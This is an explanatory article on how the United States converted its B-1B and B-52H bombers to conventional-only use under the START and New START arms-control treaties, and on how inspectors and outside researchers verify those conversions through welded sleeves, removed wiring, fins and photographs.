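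### What one conversion removed from the count

New START limited each side to 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons; 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and nuclear-equipped heavy bombers; and 1,550 warheads, with each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead. Each side had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to meet these limits (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *New START Treaty*, opening of Article II), which made the deadline 5 February 2018.

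Under New START, a "non-deployed" heavy bomber was either a test aircraft or a nuclear-equipped bomber at a repair or production facility. A nuclear-equipped bomber parked at its base without weapons still counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.

The table shows how many places the United States freed under each treaty's limits by converting one of its first 150 cruise missile carriers.

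| Conversion of one deployed bomber | START: 1,600 delivery vehicles | START: 6,000 warheads | New START: 700 deployed | New START: 800 total | New START: 1,550 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile carrier to other nuclear weapons | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise missile carrier to conventional-only | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other nuclear bomber to conventional-only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

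Under New START, converting a non-deployed nuclear bomber reduced only the total counted toward the limit of 800, because the aircraft had not counted toward the other two limits.

The warhead rule favoured bombers, counting a B-52H that could carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles as one warhead towards the limit of 1,550. Converting the bomber therefore freed almost no room under that limit. Conversion was more useful for the limits on delivery vehicles and launchers. Thirty conversions freed about 4 per cent of the 700 deployed delivery vehicles allowed, but only about 2 per cent of the 1,550 warheads. A state therefore had good reason to convert bombers if it needed room for more missiles, but not if it only needed room for more warheads.

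### Miller's "phantom" delivery vehicles

On 22 April 2010, two weeks after New START was signed, James Miller, a senior Pentagon policy official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the treaty had eliminated "phantom strategic delivery vehicles". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he meant weapons the old START had kept counting even though they no longer had a nuclear role, such as B-1 bombers and submarines that the United States had converted to conventional use.

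START produced phantoms because it counted bombers by their equipment, regardless of their assigned mission. A heavy bomber without long-range nuclear ALCMs counted by default as equipped for other nuclear weapons, unless it belonged to the conventional-only, test or training class. The Air Force could remove the B-1 from its nuclear war plans and stop training crews for the mission, but each aircraft still counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead until it had gone through the Protocol's conversion steps.

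The Navy's four refitted Ohio-class submarines were a larger case. They carried conventional cruise missiles but kept their large launch tubes, 24 to a boat. START counted every deployed submarine launcher as containing a ballistic missile. To remove the tubes from the count, the Navy would have had to cut out each submarine's missile section, or the tubes and the surrounding hull. A rebuilt boat could not have any vertical tube wide enough for the country's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile. The four boats therefore still counted as carrying 96 ballistic missiles, although they carried none.

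Miller said that the new rules let the United States take a number of delivery vehicles "off the books". He added that nuclear-capable bombers would also come off if the Air Force made them conventional-only, which officials were considering for some B-52Hs. New START required a physical change to a bomber before it could be removed from the count in this way.

### Incapable today, or for good

START and New START both required that a converted bomber be unable to deliver nuclear weapons in its present condition, but neither required the conversion to be irreversible. START required the bays and joints to be "incapable of carrying" nuclear armaments, while New START required the bomber to be incapable of employing them. START's procedures for bombers set no minimum time or cost for undoing the conversion, and neither did New START's looser rules.

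START's drafters wrote the rules for eliminating a bomber to make the result permanent. The owner had to sever the tail at a point that was obviously not an assembly joint, separate the wings, cut the fuselage in two where the wings had been attached, and leave the remains in view of satellites for up to 90 days. Cutting at an assembly joint was not enough because a crew can put a joint back together. The rules for conversion contain no similar condition. START II did include one for missile silos. Russia could keep 90 silos built for its largest missiles only if it converted them with procedures that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described as designed to make reconversion difficult.

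Under Article III of New START, reproduced in Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, an existing bomber converted into a nuclear-equipped one begins to count when it first leaves the building where workers converted it. This seems to apply to a conventional-only bomber that regained its nuclear fittings. If so, the treaty's remedy for reconversion was to count the aircraft again.

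An owner still could not meet the standard by leaving the nuclear bombs in storage, retraining the crews or taking off the pylons for the winter, since the aircraft itself would have been as capable as before. The treaty gave little guidance on changes more extensive than those measures but short of severing the fuselage. An inspector might fairly doubt that a bomber had ever been incapable if technicians could restore it in an afternoon with parts kept nearby, but few people would raise the question if the work took months at a depot. American conversions fell somewhere between these extremes, and Congress later authorised the Air Force to "reconvert" its B-52s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *After New START*.

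A conversion must make a bomber unable to use nuclear weapons and must also let inspectors confirm the change, and it can meet one requirement without meeting the other. A change inside an electronics box might stop a bomber from releasing a nuclear weapon but give an inspector almost nothing to see. A plate welded over a hardpoint is easy to confirm, but a crew with a cutting torch might remove it within days. Russia later complained that it could not confirm the result of the B-52H conversion, although Russian officials also objected that the work could be undone.

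## The B-1B: removing the nuclear role from a whole fleet

The B-1B is the only bomber type whose entire fleet the United States has converted from nuclear to conventional-only use. Rockwell built it in the 1980s to carry nuclear weapons through Soviet air defences, and the Air Force now flies about 44 of them with conventional weapons. Because every aircraft went through the same conversion, inspectors did not have to tell nuclear B-1Bs from converted ones on the same airfield.

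### Three dates for one change

Published accounts date the end of the B-1B's nuclear role anywhere from 1994 to 2011 because they refer to different events. The Pentagon first took the bomber out of its nuclear plans. Mechanics began altering the aircraft years later and finished the last one in 2011.

Sources give two dates for the first event, the end of the B-1B's nuclear role. The fact sheet *B-1B Lancer*, from Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American bomber force, says that the United States ended the nuclear mission in 1994. The Nautilus Institute's *B-1B Lancer Nuclear Rerole Plan* (2001), which draws on Air Force papers released under freedom of information law, says that the B-1B left the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1997. Both may be right, since the Pentagon announced its review of nuclear policy in September 1994 and a new edition of the war plan took effect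 in 1997.

According to the Nautilus Institute, the 1994 review also decided that the B-1 fleet could return to a nuclear role. John Deutch, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had told senators that the United States would maintain no nuclear capability for the aircraft. A "rerole plan" dated October 1998 kept nuclear bombs in reserve for the B-1, and the Air Force confirmed in November 2001 that the plan was still current. At sixteen bombs each, 63 aircraft could have carried about 1,000.

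The two sources disagree about maintenance in those years. Air Force Global Strike Command says the Air Force spent no more money on maintaining nuclear capabilities. The Nautilus Institute says maintenance procedures did not change, and that the Air Force kept up the aircraft's protection against nuclear effects and its safeguards for handling nuclear weapons. The Nautilus account is the stronger evidence for the period up to 2001 because it is based on the plan itself. It also makes START's counting rule look more reasonable, because for several years the Air Force had a written plan to rearm the bombers that James Miller later called "phantom" delivery vehicles.

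Mechanics began converting the B-1Bs under START in November 2007 and finished in March 2011, about a month after New START entered into force. START had expired in December 2009, so neither treaty was in force for part of the conversion. The United States and Russia had agreed to apply New START's conversion procedures provisionally from its signature in April 2010.

### The covers on the missile joints

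START had already required one physical difference on the B-1B, long before the conversion. The two chief negotiators, Linton Brooks and Yuri Nazarkin, exchanged letters agreeing to treat the B-1 as a nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles, which kept its warhead count at one. The agreement depended on three features, listed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Opening Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXVI (Part 1)* (2004), a set of American statements to START's compliance commission:

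- The aircraft had no large blade-shaped antenna on top of the fuselage near the middle of the wing.
- Covers, fixed by "a process equivalent to welding", closed the joints under the fuselage where missile pylons would attach. One joint on each side stayed open because mechanics also used it to jack up the aircraft.
- The bulkhead between the forward and intermediate weapons bays stayed where the factory had put it. This left each bay door 4.56 metres long, and the bays too small for a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

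The antenna was only a label, but the other two features bore directly on whether the bomber could carry the missile.

The covers caused a dispute when the United States replaced them. START did not define "a process equivalent to welding", so the other parties had reason to ask whether the new covers met that requirement. In March 2004 the United States said that crews spread metal epoxy on the cover and the airframe, pressed the two together, added rivets or bolts depending on the cover's shape, and painted over it.

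To settle the matter, the United States offered to let inspectors examine every B-1 present at each B-1 base, without counting this against the treaty's inspection quota. It also promised to explain future changes in advance unless flight safety made that impossible. Inspectors could see the covers but not the epoxy beneath them, so the Americans briefed them on the procedure before each inspection. The strength of the bond made the covers more than a label, but inspectors relied largely on the American description to judge it.

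The United States also told the other parties that if it ever restored the missile joints, it would do so at a major bomber repair facility. It said it had no plans to return the B-1 to a nuclear role.

### Sleeves, connectors and pylons

The 2007 to 2011 conversion went further and made the B-1B conventional-only. Air Force Global Strike Command lists two steps, one for weapons carried externally and one for those carried internally.

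A B-1B pylon hangs from a set of attachment points under the fuselage. Mechanics welded a cylindrical metal sleeve into the aft point of each set, so the pylon for the nuclear cruise missile could no longer be installed. An inspector standing under the aircraft could presumably check for the sleeve.

In each weapons bay, mechanics removed two cable connectors that only nuclear weapons used. These carried the pre-arm signal, an electrical command that a nuclear weapon needs before it can detonate. The bay stayed the same size, so a nuclear bomb could presumably still have fitted inside. A crew might have been able to drop it, but the bomb would not have received the signal.

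Pawlyk (2017), in *START Lanced the B-1's Nukes, But the Bomber Will Still Get New Bombs*, a report for the news site Military.com, cites Master Sergeant Brian Hudson, who managed the B-1's electronics at Global Strike Command. Hudson said that crews cut and removed bundles of wire in the bays and, as the last step, destroyed the missile pylons.

Destroying the pylons left no trace on the bomber, so inspectors could not have confirmed it by examining the aircraft. But it would have made reversing the conversion slower, because the Air Force would also have had to build new pylons or adapt others.

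### The exhibition and the yearly visits

New START needed a special rule for the B-1B, the First Agreed Statement in the treaty's Protocol, because the United States had converted most of the fleet before the treaty's procedures existed. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains how the rule worked.

New START required the United States to exhibit a converted B-1B within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Any aircraft converted before the exhibition counted as conventional-only if it had the distinguishing features recorded at the exhibition. Aircraft converted afterwards had to go through the treaty's ordinary procedure.

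Once no nuclear B-1Bs remained, the treaty no longer covered the type, and it dropped out of the database the two governments exchanged. The two B-1B bases, Ellsworth in South Dakota and Dyess in Texas, also came off the list of declared facilities. Without a further rule, Russia would have lost its chance to check the aircraft just when it needed to know that they stayed converted.

The agreed statement therefore gave Russia one inspection a year at either base. Its inspectors could choose up to three B-1Bs and confirm that each one still had the recorded features and could not use nuclear weapons. Ordinary inspections at other bases did not cover converted B-1Bs that happened to be there.

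By 2017 the visits were routine. Pawlyk reported that ten Russian officials came each year, alternating between Ellsworth and Dyess. The treaty would have allowed Russia to choose the same base every time.

Three aircraft a year is a small sample. Suppose the Air Force's 62 B-1Bs in 2017 were split evenly between the bases and it had secretly restored one. Inspectors who visited the right base and picked three of its 31 aircraft at random would have had about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the restored one. If the Air Force had restored ten of the 31, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 70 per cent. Inspectors were therefore far more likely to detect a restoration big enough to matter militarily than a single restored aircraft.

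Officials told Pawlyk that the B-1B would never be a nuclear-capable bomber again. Kenneth Vantiger, the senior arms control analyst at Global Strike Command, was more careful. He called the cost of restoring the capability a moot point. When asked whether restoring it was impossible, he replied, "Anything is possible with money and time," but added that the government was not looking to do so.

Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the defence consultancy Teal Group, thought that refitting the B-1B for nuclear weapons would be relatively cheap. He estimated that the main expense, equipping it to get through modern air defences, would be $2 billion to $3 billion or more. This was an outsider's estimate, given by email, but if he was right, the treaty changes were a minor obstacle compared with the B-1B's age. A nuclear B-1B would still need to reach its target or carry a missile that could do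 so from a distance.

### The Load Adaptable Modular pylon

The Air Force has since found a conventional use for the hardpoints that the conversion closed to nuclear missiles. On 28 August, apparently in 2019, test crews at Edwards Air Force Base in California showed commanders a B-1B with an inert conventional cruise missile on a pylon attached to one of the original hardpoints. According to Casem's *Expanded carriage demonstration showcases possible B-1B capability*, Lieutenant Colonel Dominic Ross, who managed B-1B requirements at Global Strike Command, said six of the eight hardpoints could still carry weapons. He thought the bomber's load might rise from 24 weapons to 40, depending on the pylon.

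The crews also moved the bulkhead that START had listed as a distinguishing feature, which lengthened the intermediate bay from 180 inches (about 4.6 metres) to 269 inches (about 6.8 metres). The AGM-86B, the American nuclear cruise missile, is about 6.3 metres long, so the lengthened bay would have had room for one. A test officer said maintenance crews could move the bulkhead and put it back in a few work shifts.

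The position of the bulkhead met one test for a useful difference, because it determined whether the missile fitted, but failed another, because an owner could change it within days. It no longer mattered in the same way under New START, which counted all nuclear bombers alike. Ross said the added capabilities would be conventional only, which would keep the aircraft compliant. The evidence for this was the sleeves and the missing wiring.

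Boeing then developed the Load Adaptable Modular (LAM) pylon, largely at its own expense. The B-1B's curved underside makes it hard to fit a pylon closely. Joe Stupic, who ran the Air Force's B-1 division, told reporters that Boeing addressed this with a common pylon and a kit that adapts it to any station on the aircraft.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Stupic also said that the structure for mounting a pylon was still there after the conversion, but that the wiring, the power supply and the cruise missile control box were gone. "So, a lot of work to wake it up again," he said. The welded sleeves only had to block the cruise missile pylon, so a pylon of another design can presumably attach in a way that avoids them.

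The new programme includes replacing the electrical parts. The Air Force requested just over $50 million for it in its fiscal 2026 budget. The work was to include design changes to the wiring and electronic units, and software that would let the aircraft recognise the pylons and their weapons, as The War Zone reported in *B-1B To Finally Get New External Pylons Drastically Expanding Missile Carriage Potential* (2025).

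In ground tests, Boeing's engineers first checked how the pylon connected to the aircraft and whether it would flutter, meaning vibrate dangerously in flight. By August 2024 the Air Force had begun flying it on a B-1B at Edwards, according to ExecutiveGov's *USAF Starts Flight Tests on New Boeing Modular Weapons Pylon* (2024). According to the later budget documents, a B-1B carried a 5,000-pound-class store in flight and released a test shape from the pylon.

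The Air Force gave Boeing a contract for the pylons in July 2025, with up to six for each aircraft, as The Aviationist reported in *Boeing Secures Contract to Equip B-1B Bomber with New Pylons* (2025). Each pylon could hold two weapons of about 2,000 pounds or one of more than 5,000 pounds. Six pylons could therefore add twelve conventional cruise missiles to the 24 that the B-1B already carries internally.

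In May 2026 Boeing announced that it had completed the pylon's preliminary design review, an early check that a design can meet its requirements. Boeing's *New B-1 carriage design opens the door to more missions* (2026) confirms that the pylons attach to six hardpoints originally meant for the nuclear cruise missile. On 17 November 2026 Boeing announced that the design had passed its critical design review, the last major check before manufacture. Defense Daily's *Boeing and USAF Complete CDR for B-1 Pylon* describes the next phase as preparing hardware and software for manufacturing, integration and testing. According to Báo Mới's *Vì sao máy bay ném bom B-1B mang theo giá treo*, an article on a Vietnamese news site, Boeing said by then that the pylons could double the bomber's payload but gave no date for fitting them to operational aircraft.

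The new pylons show that the conversion limited the B-1B's ability to carry heavy external loads much less permanently than its ability to use nuclear weapons. The Air Force left the load-bearing structure in place, and engineers can hang heavy weapons from it again after several years of development. But a B-1B with the new pylons still lacks the nuclear connectors in its bays, and the programme's published description includes no work to restore a nuclear arming circuit outside the aircraft.

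A pylon built for 5,000 pounds weakens one of the signs that inspectors relied on, because it could bear the weight of an AGM-86B, which is a little over 3,000 pounds. A sleeve in the old joint would no longer show that a missile of that size could not hang there, so a future inspector would have to study the pylon's wiring and the aircraft's electronics. Those are harder to interpret than a welded plug, and the owner has more reason to keep them secret.

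### Reports that the B-1B will be nuclear again

Several news sites have reported that the Pentagon has decided to use these pylons to restore the B-1B's nuclear role. VPK.name's Russian article *Пентагон возвращает бомбардировщикам B-1B возможность наносить ядерные удары* says that the Pentagon will spend about $342 million so that 44 bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Soha's Vietnamese article *Khôi phục khả năng mang vũ khí hạt nhân cho B-1B Lancer* cites The War Zone as its source for saying that the pylons are for nuclear missiles.

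The War Zone's July 2025 article on the pylons does not support this. It says the hardpoints were originally for nuclear cruise missiles, but the weapons it discusses for the new pylons are conventional cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons (those that fly at more than five times the speed of sound). The false reports may have started when someone confused the original purpose of the hardpoints with that of the new pylons.

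Some of the speculation is based on a real proposal. In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed that the Air Force Secretary and the head of U.S. Strategic Command report by December on the "feasibility of restoring nuclear capability" to the B-1B. *Boeing, USAF Conduct Preliminary Design Review of LAM Pylon for B-1B* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes the draft text, which calls for a study but does not order or fund a conversion.

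The full committee approved its version of the defence bill 44 to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House and Senate still had to agree on a common text before the requirement could become law.

The draft calls for a report describing every structural, electronic and software change that a nuclear B-1B would need, and assessing whether the aircraft could use current and planned nuclear bombs and cruise missiles. If the Air Force writes the report, it will have to give the figures and specific parts behind Vantiger's "money and time". With New START no longer in force, a restored B-1B would not count against any limit, and Russia has no right to inspect the fleet.

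## The B-52H: converting part of a fleet

The B-52H was a harder case than the B-1B because the Air Force converted only some of the aircraft, and the fleet has been mixed since 2015. At the start of 2026, by the Nautilus Institute's count, 46 active aircraft were nuclear-capable and 30 were conventional-only, all of the same model.

The Air Force split the B-52H fleet because it had to meet both a minimum fleet size set by Congress and the New START limits. In 2007 Congress rejected Air Force proposals to cut the fleet drastically and required at least 76 aircraft to stay in service for long-range strikes. Converting some of the bombers let the Air Force keep them in service without counting them under New START. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter 2024), a study for the Nautilus Institute, traces the fleet's history from 2007.

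### The same bases and the same weapons

Under New START, the Air Force kept nuclear and conventional-only bombers at the same bases, which START had forbidden. Major General William Chambers, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told reporters that the service saw "benefit" in keeping conventional-only aircraft in both of its B-52 wings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

By mid-2024, Scappatura and Tanter's aircraft list had 22 nuclear-capable and 25 conventional-only B-52Hs at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, 21 nuclear-capable and five conventional-only at Minot in North Dakota, and three nuclear-capable test aircraft at Edwards in California. Some squadrons were also mixed. The 20th Bomb Squadron at Barksdale had six nuclear-capable and four conventional-only aircraft, so the same crew could presumably fly both kinds. Knowing an aircraft's base therefore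 gave an observer very little indication of whether it was nuclear-capable, and almost none at Barksdale.

An observer could not tell a converted B-52H from an unconverted one by its conventional weapons either. Air Force Global Strike Command stated that the conversion "preserves the full conventional capabilities of the B-52", so both kinds carry the same guided bombs and conventional cruise missiles.

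By then, the B-52's only nuclear weapon was the AGM-86 air-launched cruise missile. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, reported this in *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs* after noticing that the agency that makes American nuclear weapons no longer listed the B-52 as a carrier of nuclear bombs in its budget request for 2018. But B-52s still carried a conventional version of the AGM-86 at the time, and a pylon or bomb-bay launcher that holds one version will probably hold the other, which limited what mechanics could remove.

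The B-1B carried its conventional weapons inside, so mechanics could weld a sleeve into an external joint without removing any capability the Air Force was then using. Similar work on the B-52H's wing would have reduced the aircraft's load by twelve conventional missiles, so the difference between a nuclear and a conventional B-52H had to be mostly in the electronics.

### From the first plan to the last aircraft

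When Chambers spoke, the Air Force expected to convert about 34 aircraft and had released no details of the work. He said that the conversion method was nearly through the American approval process and would go to the Russians soon, and that both parties had to approve the conversion. This went further than New START, which required that the other side be able to confirm the results of a conversion but gave it no formal veto.

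In April 2014 the Obama administration published its plan for meeting the treaty limits. The Air Force would keep 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, 42 deployed and four non-deployed. It would convert 30 active aircraft and 12 in long-term storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. Officials said converting the stored aircraft would spare them from destruction under the treaty, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

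Reservists of the 307th Bomb Wing at Barksdale finished converting the first aircraft in the summer of 2015, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*. The announcement identifies it as 61-1021, but no B-52H had that serial number, since those ordered in fiscal 1961 run only from 61-0001 to 61-0040. The aircraft was almost certainly 61-0021. Its nose carries the shortened number 1021, and the announcement's version seems to combine this with the full serial number.

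The United States exhibited a converted B-52H to Russian inspectors on 10 September 2015, the date given in a later Russian government paper. Global Strike Command announced the first conversion a week afterwards. The Air Force completed the last one by 1 March 2017, eleven months before the treaty deadline. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who then led the command, had wanted to finish early in case of unexpected complications.

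The crews converted 41 aircraft in about twenty months, roughly two a month. The wing's own maintainers converted the first one at their home base rather than at a depot. Both facts suggest that the work on each aircraft was modest.

### Forty-two planned, forty-one converted

Published figures for the conversion seem inconsistent. The plan was for 42 aircraft and the Air Force converted 41, but in 2026 it had 30 active and 10 stored conventional-only bombers, a total of 40.

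The Nautilus Institute has given two explanations for the remaining aircraft. In its January 2026 article on the end of New START, it says that the 41st converted bomber was lost in an accident. Its year-by-year chronology, *B-52H Fleet Structure and New START Treaty-related Armament Capability Changes, 2008-2024*, gives a different account, which the numbers support.

On 19 May 2016, while the conversions were still under way, a B-52H with the serial number 60-0047 burned after an aborted take-off on Guam. The Air Force kept to its plan for 46 nuclear-capable aircraft, so it converted 29 active bombers instead of the planned 30. With the twelve in storage, that made 41 conversions. The crash therefore explains why the total fell from 42 to 41, but not why it fell from 41 to 40. No other B-52H was destroyed between the crash and the end of the chronology in 2024.

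Two of the stored aircraft account for the rest. Mechanics took 60-0034 out of desert storage in May 2019 to replace the bomber lost on Guam. Once restored, it rejoined the active fleet in March 2021, bringing the number of active conventional-only B-52Hs to 30. In the same year the Air Force took 61-0009, the missing 41st aircraft, out of storage and partly dismantled it so that Boeing's engineers could use it as a model for fitting new equipment.

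The table shows the aircraft through these changes. It leaves out four ground trainers and 60-0049, a bomber that a cabin fire damaged beyond repair in January 2014.

| B-52H aircraft | 2014 | March 2017 | 2019–2020 | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, nuclear-capable | 75 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Active, conventional-only | 0 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Stored or under restoration, nuclear-capable | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
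| Stored or under restoration, conventional-only | 0 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Converted aircraft now an engineering model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Converted aircraft in total | 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The Air Force brought back the thirteenth stored bomber, 61-0007, to replace the burned aircraft and never converted it. The bomber returned to service in September 2016 as a nuclear-capable aircraft. Without it, the plan would have left 45 nuclear-capable aircraft.

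### What the mechanics changed inside

The United States has not published its own description of the work. The closest thing to official wording is second-hand, in a paper that the Russian government sent to Washington in December 2018. This paper recounts what the American side had declared to Russia three years earlier. It lists four steps:

- removing the nuclear code-enabling switch and its interconnection box
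- mounting an "inhibitor plate" in the switch's position
- removing the cable connectors that went with them
- capping the corresponding bundles of wire

The War Zone's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019) and Scappatura and Tanter quote slightly different English versions. In Scappatura and Tanter's version, an inhibitor plate also covers the position of the interconnection box. Small differences in the names of parts matter little, since both versions are translations of a Russian account of an American declaration. Scappatura and Tanter knew of no other public technical detail, apart from some comments by Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces.

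The reported steps break the electrical path between the crew and a nuclear weapon at several points. Going by its name, the switch lets the crew send the code that enables the weapons, and the box presumably connects the switch to the weapons' wiring. With both gone, the crew has no control to operate. The plate blocks the place where a replacement would go. Without the connectors, there is nothing to plug a weapon into, and the caps close off the ends of the wires.

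Podvig described the general problem in similar terms in *New START controversies* (2018), although he wrote that he had no details of the B-52H work. In his understanding, converting a bomber largely concerns the socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the aircraft. An inspector can check the socket, but it is harder to check that the equipment behind it is gone.

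The steps resemble those of the B-1B conversion, but two differences make them look less permanent. Crews cut and removed the B-1B's wire bundles, while the B-52H's seem to have stayed in place under their caps. The Russian list also has no equivalent of the B-1B's welded sleeve or destroyed pylons, because the B-52H still needed its external missile stations.

New START allowed this because its Protocol let the owner use "other procedures" that the owner had developed. That wording is broad enough to cover work on the electronics alone.

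The Russian list may not be complete. Kristensen told Scappatura and Tanter that converted aircraft also have internal indicators, including some in the bomb bay. The two researchers mention functional differences in the bay, pylons and launchers but give no details. An inspector at the 2015 exhibition may therefore have seen more than anyone has described in public. Still, Arms Control Today's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* records Russia's long-running charge that it could not confirm the conversion of the 41 bombers.

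### The fins

The public can identify a nuclear-capable B-52H by a pair of small fins, one on each side of the rear fuselage. Each is a flat, sharply angled triangle about 30 centimetres long that projects horizontally from a blister halfway up the fuselage, several metres in front of the tail. Kristensen nicknamed them "New START fins". B-52Hs without fins in that position are conventional-only.

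The fins are reportedly old antennas for electronic jamming equipment and no longer do anything. Scappatura and Tanter write only that converted aircraft lack the fins, but Kristensen told them that crews move the fins to the lower part of the fuselage. Observers therefore need to check a fin's position as well as its presence, because they might easily take an aircraft with a fin low on the fuselage for a nuclear one.

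In 2015, before the work began, Wilson told a symposium in Orlando that "it's basically going to be a box" and that it would be "outboard visible", so that people could tell which aircraft had been modified. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-52 Denuclearization Set to Begin* quotes him with gaps between these phrases. On the plainest reading, the Air Force planned to add a box to the outside of converted bombers, which would be the reverse of marking the nuclear ones with fins.

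It may have changed its mind between the speech and the first conversion. Wilson may also have been talking about two things, since the reported work does involve a box inside the aircraft, and the quotation omits whatever connected the box to the visible sign. No public document settles the question. Both versions would have given observers the same information, because in a fleet with two kinds of aircraft, marking either kind also identifies the other.

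The fins are purely external differences in SALT II's terms. They are nonworking antennas that play no part in launching weapons, so they have less connection with the mission than the B-52G's strakelets, which at least brought in cooling air.

The fins therefore work only if the owner is honest, as the strakelets did. A nuclear-capable B-52H without its fins would look like a converted bomber but could still launch its nuclear missiles. Leaving fins on a converted bomber would only make the American nuclear force look larger than it was. Any mark placed on the more dangerous version of a weapon has this weakness, because a cheater gains by removing it.

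The Air Force's B-52H ground trainers, bombers that no longer fly and are used to train mechanics, carry a stronger sign. Starting in 2013, the Air Force removed their entire vertical tails to meet New START's requirements. A B-52 cannot fly any mission without its vertical tail, and the missing tail is visible by satellite. The Air Force could not make such a drastic change to the 30 bombers it wanted to keep flying.

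The fins are also hard to see from above. At the resolution of 20 to 30 centimetres that Maksimov claimed for space photographs, a fin would appear as about one point. American officials presented the outward sign as a way to make Russia's monitoring easier, and inspectors walking along a row of parked bombers were best placed to use it.

Scappatura and Tanter list three things Russia had to accept to rely on the fins. First, the changes inside the exhibited aircraft prevented it from using nuclear weapons. Second, the Air Force had made the same changes to the other forty. Third, the absence of fins reliably marked the converted aircraft. The fins are not evidence for any of these. Inspectors could test the first at the exhibition and the second by looking inside other aircraft at the bases. The third followed only if both checks were satisfactory.

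Serial numbers made the arrangement more reliable than the fins alone would have. New START gave every bomber a unique identifier, and the two governments agreed to use existing serial numbers. A B-52H displays its full number in small print below the cockpit and a shortened form on the nose and tail. Russia received the status of each aircraft in the treaty's data exchanges. If the Air Force had secretly removed the fins from an aircraft it had declared nuclear, an inspector or a photographer could have noticed the mismatch.

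That protection is also limited, because it would not reveal a bomber that the Air Force had declared converted and stripped of its fins but left unaltered inside. Only an inspection of the cockpit and bomb bay could detect that, and inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Russia's own bombers needed no such mark. All the Tupolev-95MS and Tupolev-160 aircraft under the treaty were nuclear-capable, and Russia had not converted any.

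### Sorting 76 bombers from photographs

B-52Hs regularly visit or operate from allied countries, including Britain, Spain and Australia, where the United States planned to base up to six at a time at Tindal in the north. The United States neither confirms nor denies the presence of nuclear weapons on its aircraft. In Scappatura and Tanter's view, this policy leaves people in those countries unable to learn even whether a visiting B-52 could carry them. They tried to answer that question using public photographs of the fins, although Russia had already received the same information under the treaty.

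Their evidence was ordinary. They used pictures that aviation photographers had posted online, along with official publicity photographs from the American and allied governments. For each aircraft they looked for one main photograph and at least one other in support. They asked four things of a photograph:

- whether it clearly showed a fin, or clearly showed that there was none
- when the photographer took it
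- how reliable that date was
- whether the aircraft's number was legible

The answers put each classification at one of five levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Date of photograph | Evidence for the date | Aircraft number |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | After 5 February 2018 | Camera data in the file, or an official source | Legible |
| Moderate | 1 March 2017 to 5 February 2018 | Camera data in the file, or an official source | Legible |
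| Low | After 1 March 2017 | Neither | Legible |
| Very low | After 1 March 2017 | Not required | Not legible |
| None | Before 1 March 2017, or unknown | – | – |

A photograph also rated "none" if the part of the fuselage where the fin would be was not clear.

Scappatura and Tanter chose March 2017 as their first date because the Air Force was still converting aircraft before then, so a bomber with fins might have lost them a month later. After March 2017, an aircraft's status rested on an American statement that the work was complete. They chose 5 February 2018 as the second date because the treaty's limits also applied from then, which they thought was a reason for somewhat more trust.

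Of the 76 active aircraft, 46 were classified as nuclear-capable and 30 as conventional-only, with high confidence in 75 cases. The exception was 60-0018, a bomber at Minot. A photograph dated November 2022 clearly shows its fin, but the file contains no data to verify the date, and no suitable second picture was found.

Anyone can repeat the work, because the study gives the source of every photograph. The method also improves on earlier lists. In 2022 the aviation writer Jon Lake published a classification of the whole fleet in a magazine-style book on the B-52H. His classification differed from Scappatura and Tanter's in many cases, and the three resolved the differences through discussion.

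The fins have already helped to correct a news report. In March 2023 a Voice of America correspondent reported that a "nuclear-capable B-52" had exercised with South Korean forces over the Yellow Sea. Kristensen saw in the South Korean defence ministry's video that the aircraft, 60-0025, had no fins, so it was a conventional-only bomber and the report of a nuclear signal to North Korea was wrong.

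In the study, however, "high confidence" means that a photograph shows the fin present or missing on an identifiable aircraft on a known date. It does not measure confidence that the fin indicates what people think it does, or that mechanics did the work inside. For the stored bombers, the researchers accepted American declarations. Some photographs were also several years old by 2024. The main picture of 60-0005, for example, dates from March 2019, and the classification assumes that nothing had changed since.

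There is little documentary evidence for what the fins mean. Kristensen told Scappatura and Tanter that, to his knowledge, public documents "do not... explicitly say 'this fin shows the bomber is nuclear-capable'". He based his descriptions on what Air Force officials had told him on several occasions. Other B-52 researchers and photographers had heard much the same from Air Force personnel, so the knowledge was fairly widespread but informal.

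Two pieces of evidence support the officials' account. First, photographs of the fins divided the fleet into 46 and 30, exactly the division the United States had declared. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the fins had nothing to do with the treaty. Second, 61-0021, apparently the aircraft that the Air Force publicly identified as its first conversion, had no fins when Kristensen photographed it in September 2022. This is the only case in which both the Air Force's statement and the sign on the aircraft are public, and they agree. Neither piece of evidence concerns the wiring.

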